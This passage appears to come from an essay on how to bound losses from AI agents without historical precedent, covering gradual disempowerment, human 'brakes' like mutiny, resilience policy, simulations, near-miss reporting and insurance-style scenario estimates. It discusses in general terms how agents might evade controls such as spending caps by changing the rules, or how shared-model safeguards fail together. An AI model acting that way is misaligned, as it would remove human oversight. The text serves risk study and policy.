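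The total of a permanent loss also depends on how much weight we give to future years, and we can't learn the right weight from any historical record. Suppose people lose the equivalent of 1% of a year's output every year for ever. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the losses add up to about a third of a year's output, roughly the loss from a typical banking crisis in a rich country. If each year counts for only 0.5% less, they add up to two years' output, and if all years count equally, the sum has no limit.

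The usual reply is that slow harm leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's model and the one by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise and fight back when they think a technology threatens them.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, but this shows only that resistance could fail. Their closest precedent, governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, is mixed. They note that such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one.

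Tobacco is a useful test of whether people respond to slow harm. By the 1950s, researchers had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965, and it took roughly 60 years for this to fall to around one in ten. Kulveit and colleagues mention the industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the 20th century. People did eventually respond, but by then tobacco had killed more people than the Second World War without ever causing a crisis. They could respond because they could still vote, sue and pass laws, the sort of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

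Resistance could itself cause harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before the AI exists. If fear of losing control led to violent conflict, past wars and revolutions would again be relevant precedents.

### Brakes that depend on people

In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British fleet. Their mutiny grew into a revolution, and within two weeks the emperor had abdicated and the war was over. Germany was already losing, but the mutiny shows that a war could continue only while enough people were willing to fight it.

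Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits of this kind have restrained even the worst governments and ideologies. A government that harms too many people risks a revolt or soldiers who refuse its orders. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. Autonomous weapons might not refuse orders, and AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after it had destroyed the people who believed in it. The worst past failures would then set too low a bound on how bad failures among AI agents could be, because they happened while these limits still applied.

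Agents might also act too quickly for people to adapt. Societies have slowly learned to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce new versions of such problems faster than people can learn to recognise them.

But human brakes were often weak when they mattered most. Most German soldiers in the Second World War kept fighting until the Allies had occupied their country. Clauset and colleagues found that severe civil wars tended to de-escalate but that large wars between states did not. The worst cases therefore already show what can happen when people don't stop. Losing the remaining brakes could still make things worse, but perhaps by less than the argument suggests. Most agents also have nothing to do with these brakes. An agent that answers customers' questions about parcels, for example, doesn't replace a soldier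 or a voter.

Agents can have safeguards that people lack. A provider can pause a model, limit how often it acts, or run different agents on different models. Owners can also set limits in advance. If a company runs 10,000 agents, each agent can spend at most $500 a day, and the company can always shut them down within two days, they can't spend more than $10 million. This limit doesn't depend on any precedent. But it holds only if the agents can't change the rules, and it covers only spending. An agent that spends nothing can still delete a hospital's records. A company may also hesitate to shut its agents down if it no longer employs anyone who can do the work.

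Agents may sometimes handle shocks better than people do. They don't get tired or catch diseases, so they could have kept processing hospital paperwork during the pandemic. But the experimental evidence is mixed. One short warning protected agents from harmful messages, but another caused a traffic jam, and Kohli's simulated agents made a slow crash milder but a fast one worse.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader case for expecting society to cope. They argue that established patterns from earlier technologies probably apply to AI too. They consider slow harms such as growing inequality and loss of trust extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before a shock to reduce the damage it does.

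Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies for this into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press. The second builds up knowledge and expertise, for instance by making developers more open and hiring technical staff in government. The third provides defences that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth spreads AI more widely through competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

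They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because restriction would increase common exposure. They cite the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as an example.

In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor use computer worms as an example of successful adaptation. Companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and improved how they distributed patches. Nobody had to restrict access to computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had a large advantage for a time, when even 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They also say that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for companies to adopt it, and that governments have done too little to prepare.

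Resilience seems a good policy under almost any view of AI, but it doesn't set a limit on harm, because how much it reduces harm depends on what people do in the coming years. The record of computer worms shows how much damage they did given the defences people eventually built, but no such record exists yet for agents.

The past can still show what has changed. Steinhardt treats historical rates of catastrophe partly as a baseline that makes the new features of AI easier to see. One can also ask what ended each past crisis and whether it would work on agents. A guarantee of bank deposits, for instance, would keep an agent from joining a bank run only if the agent's instructions or training led it to take the guarantee into account.

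### What could replace a precedent

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes estimates of asteroid risk that rely on many small events and a good reason to believe that large ones follow the same rules. A substitute for precedent among AI agents would need both many small failures and a similarly good reason to extrapolate from them to large ones.

Simulations can easily supply the small events. A researcher can run a population of agents thousands of times and vary the models, connections and safeguards. If a disaster never occurs in 10,000 independent runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that its probability per run is below about 3 in 10,000, but only in the simulated world.

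Every simulation also has a largest possible loss, which may only reflect what the researcher left out. Kohli's simulated market contained no banks, for example, so it could not show a bank failing. A simulation could support a defensible limit only if it used measured behaviour from deployed agents, included people's responses, and correctly predicted real failures that its designers had not used to build it. Whatever stops the losses in the simulation would also have to exist in reality. If a simulated failure stops because every payment system has a daily cap, someone should check that real payment systems have one.

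Records of near misses would provide real-world evidence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a good model. It collects confidential reports from pilots and others about dangerous situations, including ones that ended safely. Pilots have a reason to report their own mistakes, since reporting can protect them from penalties for unintentional violations.

Suppose that agents get past all but the last safeguard against a certain failure 200 times a year, and the last one fails once in 1,000 times. The full failure should happen about once in five years. But if all the safeguards run on the same model, an input that fools the earlier ones may well fool the last one too, and the failure would then be much more frequent than that. Reports would have to record which safeguard stopped each incident and what it had in common with the others.

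Existing records fall far short of this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists chose to cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that even Europe's compulsory reporting has important gaps. It illustrates the danger of underreporting with the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If companies report only one near miss in ten, the real rate is ten times the recorded one. A useful record would also count how many agents were running and for how long, since 200 near misses among a thousand agents is a far higher rate than 200 among a billion.

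Even a complete record would be better evidence of how often failures happen than of how large they can get. In aviation, the number of seats on a plane limits how many passengers a crash can kill. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a limit on what each one can do and how many can fail together, and investigators would have to establish that limit separately.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to study events that have never happened. The method is modelled on an exercise for US insurers under the government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

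For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate the chance of such an event and the loss it would cause. An agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission another scenario. The writers and underwriters would work independently, which should help keep a frightening story from inflating the estimates.

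The calculation multiplies each scenario's expected frequency by its average loss, then adds the results. With invented figures, a scenario that happens 0.02 times a year and costs $10 billion contributes $200 million a year, and one that happens 0.001 times a year and costs $500 billion contributes $500 million. The total is $700 million a year. An analyst who relied on history and noticed only a quarter of this risk would underestimate the expected loss by $525 million a year.

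Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Nobody can check an estimate against a disaster that never happened. The method deliberately leaves out slow changes, so it can't address gradual disempowerment. Analysts will still fail to imagine some events, and a long list of scenarios could make them overconfident that they have thought of everything. The mathematics also assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they all underestimate the same thing, such as how many companies depend on one model, writing more scenarios won't correct the error.

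The method also produces an average, while setting a limit requires knowing about the extremes. A more realistic goal might come from insurance regulation. In the European Union, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An equivalent for agents would be a loss with at most a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. To calculate it, underwriters would have to estimate the full range of losses in each scenario instead of one figure. The scenarios would also have to include combinations of crises, because adding up separate losses misses how crises make each other worse.

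The result would still need an allowance for events that nobody has imagined. Ecologists have a method for counting fish that might help. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two teams could do the same with scenarios, each writing a list independently. If one team writes 40, the other writes 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50/20 = 100. The teams have found 70 different scenarios, so about 30 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because some scenarios are much easier to think of than others and both teams will tend to find those. The method also doesn't estimate how much harm the missing scenarios would do, which the limit depends on.
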